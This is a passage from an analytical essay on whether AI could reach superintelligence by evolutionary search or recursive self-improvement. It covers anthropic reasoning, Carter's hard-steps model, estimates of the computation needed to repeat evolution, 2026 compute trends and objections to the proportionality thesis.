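Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

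Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1 per cent. Your room number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

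Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would create a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which leaves heads and tails equally likely.

Two hypotheses about evolution, equally likely at first, can take the place of the coin. The easy hypothesis is that nearly every planet with life develops intelligence, and the hard one is that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under SSA, if the reference class is civilisations, every member finds that evolution succeeded whichever hypothesis is true, so the observation leaves the two equally likely. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one because it predicts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if all the other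 evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely.

The two assumptions give different results because SSA weights hypotheses by the share of observers who would see what we see, while SIA weights them by the number. SIA favours a moderate difficulty rather than the lowest, with intelligence usually taking billions of years but appearing fairly reliably. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years, and aliens might have reached Earth before we evolved.

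Accepting SIA would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has a serious drawback. Anyone who does so and gives any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are, without any astronomical evidence. SSA also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin story includes only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads.

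In a reply to critics of his paper, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA. But he thought that observer effects and the complexity of evolution raised enough doubts to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument that people could build an AI by simulating a human brain. This seems right, because an argument that depends so heavily on an unsettled question in philosophy should not carry much weight by itself. That is a reason to ask what the details of evolutionary history can add under SSA.

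### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, not that any step happened twice or in other branches of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is therefore real evidence about how readily those traits evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give a calculation for echolocation. If the hypotheses that it evolves on 1 per cent and on 100 per cent of planets like ours start out equally likely, finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first.

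Several animals seem to have become fairly intelligent independently of us. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, and for their size they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1985) describes small octopuses learning to open containers of food. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without being trained to, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as non-human apes.

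This is good evidence that no astronomically unlikely step lies between the worm-like ancestor and an animal about as intelligent as a crow. It is much weaker evidence about what came before or after. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so their origin could have required extraordinary luck. Some hidden feature of the ancestor's brain could have required it too. Eyes show how later evolution might depend on such a feature. They evolved many times with very different structures, but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

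The ancestor's brain might also have been unusually easy to extend. If most early brain designs could never have led to human-level intelligence, and the first design to appear usually filled the available niches, then most planets would never produce human-level intelligence. Observers would exist only where the first design happened to be suitable. On those planets, animal intelligence would evolve repeatedly, as it did on Earth, and observers would underestimate how hard it was for a suitable brain to evolve in the first place.

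There is also no second example of human-level intelligence. This would be strong evidence that such intelligence doesn't evolve easily if other species had had a fair chance, but they may not have. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) mention Neanderthals as a possible example of a similar species that humans drove out. They also cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacked a precursor in other animals. Such precursors make the last step look easier, but they don't show how likely it was. In the Avida experiments, fewer than half of the populations evolved the hardest function, even when every simpler one was rewarded.

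### Hard steps

The timing of evolution also remains useful evidence despite the objection. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter thought it odd that intelligence had taken about as long to appear as the Sun lasts, since the two have no obvious connection.

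Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than a star like the Sun ages, we should probably have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it typically takes about as long, the timescales of biology and stellar physics match only by coincidence. If it typically takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, but where it does evolve, it will usually appear late, as it did on Earth. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any particular planet.

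He modelled this with "hard steps", which are necessary steps that take much longer on average than the time available. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T, and that a step happens at a constant rate λ once it becomes possible. For a hard step, λT is much smaller than 1, and it is roughly the probability that the step happens in time. If two hard steps have to happen in a fixed order, the probability is about λ₁λ₂T²/2, because half of the possible pairs of dates are in the wrong order. For n steps, it is about

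λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!

The chance of completing all n hard steps therefore grows as the nth power of the available time. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligence.

The model also predicts when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. Each hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the dates on these planets are spread like n random points on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last gap is the time left after intelligence appears. The rates λ determine how many planets succeed but do not affect the average spacing, so the average gap is the same whether a step takes a trillion years on average or a hundred billion.

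The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. Someone has one hour to pick all five in a row, and we hear only about the successes. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones each take about 0.2 to 0.3 hours. This would be true even if one of the hard locks normally took a million years.

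The same mathematics describes cancer, which requires several rare mutations in one cell. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces the cancer model to 1953 and notes that data on when cancer occurs confirm its power law. The mathematics is therefore sound, but the history of life may not fit its assumptions.

The time left on Earth gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. In 1983 Carter assumed that about half of the Sun's life remained, which suggested one or two steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) used a newer estimate that Earth had used up about five-sixths of its habitable period. If there are n hard steps, the last one comes on average after n/(n + 1) of the period, so five-sixths suggests about five steps. Carter proposed five if all of our evolution took place on Earth,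 or six if life began on Mars. But these estimates are very uncertain. Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years that remain, and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and the first life.

The upper limit on the number of hard steps is more useful for the question of AI. If a planet evolves intelligence within the available time T, the probability that it does so by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report a 21 per cent probability of completing seven hard steps with at least 1.1 billion years to spare, as Earth did, so seven is quite possible. For a hundred steps, the same formula gives about three in ten billion. Earth therefore can't have got through hundreds of hard steps by luck, and there was probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of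 chimpanzees.

This limits how many steps in evolution could have required great luck. If those steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, they don't matter to a programmer, who already has a computer. But the timing doesn't limit how improbable each step could be. A single step with a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit, and it could be a step in the evolution of the brain.

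The limit itself may also be too low. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. In this version, planets complete all the steps mainly when they happen in quick succession between disasters, so there could be more hard steps than the spacing suggests. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this possibility and expected the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives the steps more chances to happen.

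### How unlikely were the steps?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate the rates of the evolutionary transitions. They initially assumed almost nothing about how long each transition takes on average, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions on Earth, and corrected for the fact that observers exist only where every transition happened in time.

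They assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for about another billion years. They dated the first life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion years ago and sex to 1.2 billion years ago. The table gives the probability that the true chance of intelligence evolving on a planet like Earth is above a given level.

| Transitions in the model | Chance above 1%, before using the dates | Chance above 1%, after using the dates | Chance above one in 10¹², after using the dates |
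|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

With three transitions, taking the dates into account lowers the probability that the chance is above 1 per cent from 27 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This is mostly because the dates rule out very fast transitions, which would have happened much earlier.

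But the dates put almost no limit on how slow the transitions might be. As the average time becomes extremely long, the fit to the data levels off instead of getting worse, for the same reason that very hard locks, if picked before a deadline, all take about the same time on average. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends heavily on the upper limit that the researchers chose in advance for the average time. In the model with three transitions, lowering this limit to about 6 billion years would make the chance as likely to be above 10 per cent as below it.

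Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such low limits unrealistic, with some justification, since choosing a limit of 6 billion years comes close to assuming the answer. But they admit that 10¹⁰ billion years was an arbitrary choice. If the model is right, their result is therefore fairly strong evidence that intelligent life is not common, but weak evidence that it is astronomically rare. The result does not show that brains were the difficult part. If nearly all of the improbability lay in the origin of life, civilisations would be extremely rare even if nearly every planet with animals produced one.

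Finding a second, independent origin of any of the transitions would greatly change the result, because it would rule out extreme rarity for that transition. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would also greatly change the result, because it makes very slow transition rates almost impossible.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues doubt that any hard steps are needed. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. These steps seem unlikely mainly because each appears to have happened only once. But later examples could have died out without leaving a trace, or the first species to make the step could have taken over the niche and kept others from following.

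The single-celled organism *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a major evolutionary step could disappear. Complex cells have apparently captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of themselves twice, though biologists long believed this had happened only once. The first capture, more than a billion years ago, led to over 500,000 species of land plants. The second, by an ancestor of *Paulinella* 90 to 140 million years ago, involved different bacteria, and only three species with this trait are known. If this small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

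They attribute the late arrival of humans to Earth being unsuitable for them until recently. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably reach this until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for roughly the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. Animals and complex cells need much less oxygen, but there was probably too little even for them during about the first half of Earth's history.

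In 2007 Carter thought that oxygen fitted his model, because living things produced it and so its slow rise could itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually. They accept that if the rise was unlikely, the hard steps would be geological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version in which the last two transitions could happen only once there was enough oxygen. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in 10¹². But this version uses the same upper limit on how slow the transitions could be, so it has the same weakness as their main result.

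Mills and colleagues propose a test of the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have disproved. If their account is right, oxygen should be common in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets that are old enough, but it should be rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

If they are right, the evolutionary argument for AI becomes stronger, because the lack of a suitable atmosphere delayed evolution for much of the four billion years, and a programmer doesn't need one. But extinct or suppressed rivals can only explain why a step looks unique, not show that it was easy. There is positive evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to crows and octopuses was not extremely hard for evolution. For the steps before and after that stretch, the evidence mostly leaves the question open.

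### Beyond the human level

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it covers only human-level intelligence. Natural selection has never produced a superintelligence, at least on Earth, so there is no example to copy. To get to superintelligence, Chalmers needs the premise that whatever method produces human-level AI will be extendible, meaning easy to improve.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, and that a series of ever smaller improvements may never get far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, for example, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Chalmers replied that he needed only a "small finite extendibility", enough to get from an average human to something above the most intelligent human. Beyond that, he relied on AI systems designing better ones, with each improvement at least as large as some fixed amount.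 This answers McDermott's point about the limits of a method, but Chalmers's answer to the worry about shrinking gains depends on the proportionality thesis, which may be false.

Evolutionary search has a good chance of meeting this modest requirement. The human brain was not the result of a search for maximum intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often requires more energy or a longer childhood, and selection will work against it if these disadvantages outweigh the benefits. An engineer could provide plentiful energy and select directly for intelligence. The most intelligent people also have the same basic kind of brain as everyone else, which suggests that a design good enough for average human intelligence can be improved without starting again. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also as intelligent as evolution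 could make it.

But running the same search for longer may not be enough. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* notes that an evolutionary algorithm has to be carefully tailored to its problem, and the problem must have suitable properties. Avida ran out of useful rewards, and a set-up that rewards every step up to human level could do the same just above that level. Engineers would then have to design a new environment or evaluator. Chalmers's definition allows for such changes, but extending the method would then depend on the engineers' understanding as well as on selection. Faster hardware would not solve the problem, because Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

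Chalmers also suggests that evolution might count as an indirect kind of self-improvement, because less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones by reproducing. But our ancestors did not choose their mutations or design the tests that selected them, and becoming more intelligent gave them little control over either. An evolved AI that could study its own program might be able to choose changes to it and design the tests that select among them.

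## The computation needed to repeat evolution, 2012–2026

Even if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, repeating evolution on computers may take more computation than anyone will ever have. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution in one year, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total number of operations needed (FLOP).

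### Ten trillion trillion neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only evolution since the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because a programmer already has electricity and doesn't need to re-evolve the chemistry that cells use to get energy. This greatly reduces the computation needed, because about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

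Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals, because testing candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search, and testing a brain probably means running it. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. They multiplied it by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

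To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron = 10³⁴ × FLOPS per neuron.

The computation needed per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The table gives the computing speed required for each type of model and the total number of operations in a year at that speed.

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
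|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many parts | 1.2–12 billion | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰–4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one seems too low by a factor of 1,000. Getting 10³¹ would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, or about one operation every 17 minutes.

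The correction supports their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. They wrote that another century of this growth would not close the gap. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS but still be a thousand times too slow for 10³⁴.

More chips would let a simulation of evolution run more animals at once, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for the next generation, because generations and the moments of each animal's life have to happen in order. If the simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, which is common for neurons, a billion years takes 3 × 10¹⁹ consecutive steps. Finishing in a year would require 10¹² steps per second. That is several hundred times the clock rate of a modern chip, and one step usually takes many clock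 cycles. Programmers would have to accept a run of many centuries or make the simulated lives much shorter or cruder.

### Savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude

Most natural selection did little to produce intelligence. Much of it acted on the competition between parasites and immune systems. In very dangerous environments, animals often died before their ability to learn could benefit them. The same lethal mutations kept occurring, because evolution has no mechanism for using the fact that similar changes tend to have similar effects. A programmer could avoid much of this inefficiency and also set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. A good test might take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

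But Shulman and Bostrom had no good way to estimate the savings, which they thought could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁴ FLOPS, these savings would leave 10²⁹, 10²⁴ or 10⁹, the last of which is slower than an ordinary phone. Starting from 10⁴⁴, they would leave 10³⁹, 10³⁴ or 10¹⁹. The estimate therefore rules out copying evolution by brute force, but it barely limits how much computation a more efficient search might need.

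The largest savings look unlikely, at least with known methods. If a search needed only 10⁹ FLOPS, artificial life researchers would have had enough computing power decades ago. The savings also depend heavily on having a good series of intelligence tests, which nobody has yet. Some of the apparent waste may have been useful, as the parasites in Tierra were, so a programmer who removed every arms race would have to find another source of new problems.

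### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to predict when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. The lowest starts from the computation that one human brain does from birth to about age 32, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

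Cotra assumed that our average ancestor over this period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. There are between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes alive today, and she used 10²¹ as the typical population. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOPS. Neurons are roughly 600 million years old, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

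10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

To do this in a year, a computer would need about 3 × 10³³ FLOPS, close to the corrected low end of the 2012 estimate. The estimates agree partly by luck, since Cotra counted worms and Shulman and Bostrom mainly counted insects. If simulating each of their 10²⁴ insect neurons takes 1,000 FLOPS, insects alone would have done a hundred times as much computation per second as Cotra allowed for all animals.

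Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as close to an upper bound because she expected engineers to do better than natural selection. Natural populations are as large as their food and space allow, which is probably far more than an efficient search needs. Survival is also a noisy measure of ability, since bad luck can kill a clever animal. Existing AI had already beaten evolution on some tasks. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP, less than Cotra estimated our ancestors' brains combined did in one second.

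She thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. She also gave reasons why 10⁴¹ might be too low. For example, the cells that came before true neurons may have mattered, and for the tiniest animals, simulating the DNA could take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She expected that engineers could improve on evolution, but she left the figure at 10⁴¹, partly to allow for such omissions.

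AlphaStar is good evidence that training can take far less computation than evolution did, but DeepMind trained it with gradients, which natural selection doesn't have. Cotra's 90 per cent estimate also covers any training method that researchers could have put together with 2020 algorithms. Her estimate is therefore mainly evidence that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough for some method, and weaker evidence that an evolutionary search would succeed with that much.

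### The cost of a world

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that repeating evolution would also require simulating the environment the brains react to, just as training AlphaGo requires keeping track of the Go board as well as running the network. Sempere didn't know how detailed that environment would have to be. It might be as simple as the video game Minecraft, which runs on a home computer of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, or as complex as the entire Earth.

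Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the computation needed to simulate an environment. They calculated that running Minecraft on one computer for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer used to simulate the atmosphere for that long would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. But one home computer can't simulate an environment for 10²¹ animals, and a global weather model is much too coarse to represent something as small as a worm.

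The total computation depends on how many animals can share a computer. If each of Cotra's worms needed its own computer running Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the brains would be a negligible part of it. If the computers were instead spread evenly over the Earth's surface, including the oceans, doubling Cotra's estimate would provide one for every 25 square metres. That sounds like enough for a fairly rich world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and made little progress.

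Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the agents in them. These views are plausible for chess or mathematics, but simple worlds have not worked well for open-ended evolution. The inhabitants of Tierra, Avida and POET all ran out of interesting things to do, and nobody knows how much richer a world has to be to avoid this. Kakade, Brantley and Walsman (2025) are studying a related question, how the size of the world and the population affects which behaviours emerge, with a new simulator that supports much larger worlds and populations than before. Their agents have no goals or rewards, only reproduction, mutation and selection.

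Using the real world instead of a simulated one wouldn't help much. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving the evolving minds robot bodies, but robots have to operate in real time, so important steps in evolution could take millions of years to repeat.

Other critics have tried to put a limit on the computation needed to simulate everything, including bodies and environments. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger's estimate for simulating life atom by atom. It assumes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million for other organisms and their surroundings, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The factor of a million is a guess, and one operation per atom per second is almost certainly too few. But nobody has given a good reason why evolving intelligence should require simulating every atom.

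Ege Erdil started from energy instead. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, and Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Together, these limit how much computation could have happened on Earth. After reducing that limit to account for the inefficiency of living things and for energy that evolution never used, Erdil got about 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's theoretical limit with the actual energy efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly less than Cotra's figure. They offer this as an upper bound, but it limits only the computation that living things did. As they point out, simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

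These calculations also assume that one run of evolution is enough. Erdil thought correcting for the observation selection effect could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude, or not at all if the important abilities evolved recently.

### Does the anchor matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that AI progress depends on new ideas, so the computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much a future algorithm will need. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, replied to sceptics more generally. He accepted most of their criticisms but argued that the method was useful for setting limits. This is a reasonable defence of Cotra's forecast, which gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent of the weight. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to repeat evolution, because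 they would actually need the amount of computation the anchor estimates, and that estimate may be too low.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened afterwards. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Training computation grew about as fast as she expected, but better algorithms made each operation about three times as effective every year, whereas she had assumed a gain of roughly 30 per cent. Together, the two trends raised effective computation 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

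That progress came from training neural networks with gradients, mostly on human data. There is no reason to expect it to reduce the computation needed to simulate an ecosystem threefold every year. It also happened with far less computation than the evolution anchor, which suggests that AI developers may never need to repeat evolution, but doesn't make repeating it any easier.

### Computing power in 2026

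According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the largest training run of known size as of mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large.

All the world's AI chips together are still far too slow to repeat evolution. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that their combined computing power exceeded that of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the low precision used for AI, so the total was about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP a second. Even if every chip were used only for this, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 200 billion years.

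Epoch AI found that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it will increase tenfold every 1/log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 2.5 years, and by ten orders of magnitude in about 25 years. The total would be around 3.5 × 10²² FLOPS by the end of 2026. The table gives the time until all AI chips together could repeat evolution in a year.

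| Estimate | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Years of growth at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end with savings of 10 orders | 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Cotra | 3 × 10³³ | 28 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 10³⁴ | 29 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, realistic electrical behaviour | 10⁴⁰ | 44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10⁴⁴ | 54 |

No single project will get all the chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 23 times a month, and expected another data centre, Colossus 2, to more than double this by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a year of computation at Colossus 2 would come to about 10²⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven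 months since August 2024, but it can't keep growing faster than the total across all sites for long.

Growth is already slower than the roughly sixfold rate of 2023, and money may soon slow it further. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending after that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. The largest training runs have also grown partly because they last about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they could last a full year by around 2029, and that longer runs are unlikely under current conditions.

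Energy is a harder limit. The 15 million H100 equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed. At that efficiency, Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 17,000 years. Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing a bit at room temperature, so if an operation erases a hundred bits, chips could become about two million times more efficient. Even then, the same total would take roughly fifty times the energy that humanity uses in a year. Better chips and more of them are therefore unlikely to close the gap within 25 years, unless programmers also find a search that needs many orders of magnitude less computation than natural selection did.

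## The argument that each gain is harder than the last, 2012–2024

A self-improving AI does not have to repeat natural selection, so it may not need the enormous amount of computation estimated for evolution. But it must keep finding improvements. If the difficulty of finding them grows faster than the system's ability to find them, progress will slow and may stop short of superintelligence.

Chalmers bases the argument for an intelligence explosion on the assumption that gains don't get harder. Under this assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, any gain in intelligence brings at least an equal percentage gain in design ability. Suppose people can build an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that AI can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and 49 such generations would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred.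 The argument only requires the thesis to hold for one kind of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. His main reason for optimism was that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

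Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also thought that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

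Chalmers can partly answer the second objection. A formal version of the argument replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability, such as programming. But an explosion in programming ability would lead to superintelligence only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improved along with it. Thorstad's first objection is harder to answer, because one early success is very little evidence about whether the hundredth round of improvement would succeed.

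### When difficulty grows as the square

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind will probably rise faster than the mind's intelligence. He compared designing minds with simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because even the fastest approximate methods take four times as much work when the number of particles doubles. If designing intelligence is similar, a mind twice as intelligent would take four times as much work to design.

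In the original version of his example, an AI twice as intelligent as its design team could design only a worse AI. If the team is at level 1 and its effort is just enough to design a system at level 1, then the AI, at level 2, can put in twice the effort. Because difficulty grows as the square of the level, the AI can design a system at level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 per cent of its own level. But the team could not have built the AI, because a level 2 system requires four times the team's effort. Gwern also pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could easily "design" a system as intelligent as itself by making a copy.

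Naam's updated version avoids this problem. If a team at level 1 can build an AI at level 2, then that AI, with twice the effort, can build one at 2 × √2, or about 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent. The next AI reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent, and the one after that 3.67. The series approaches 4 but never passes it.

Naam concluded that there would be no takeoff, which is correct for this model. But level 4 is four times the level of the whole team that built the first AI, which might be superintelligence, depending on the scale. The example is therefore better evidence against an explosion than against superintelligence.

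The ceiling also comes from the strange assumption that every AI has the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch, whereas engineers usually build on earlier work. Suppose instead that design work accumulates, and that reaching level I takes I² units of work in total. The AI at level 2 then already contains 4 units of work, so reaching level 4, which takes 16 in total, requires only 12 more.

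If the AI does work at a rate equal to its intelligence, the rate of progress follows from the chain rule:

d(I²)/dt = I, so 2I × dI/dt = I, and dI/dt = 1/2.

Intelligence therefore grows at a steady rate, with no upper limit. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the unit of time is a year, going from level 2 to 4 takes 4 years, from 4 to 8 takes 8, and from 8 to 16 takes 16.

Effort might also grow as the square of intelligence if an AI that was twice as intelligent could also run on twice as many computers, perhaps because it earned more money. If the rate of work is I²/2, which equals the earlier rate at level 2, then dI/dt = I/4. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every 2.8 years. So the same difficulty can produce a ceiling, steady growth or exponential growth, depending on how effort changes.

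In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam thought it quite plausible that difficulty rises exponentially with intelligence. Steady gains in intelligence would then require exponentially growing effort. When Naam was writing, nobody knew how quickly difficulty rises for AI, though researchers have since tried to measure the returns to effort.

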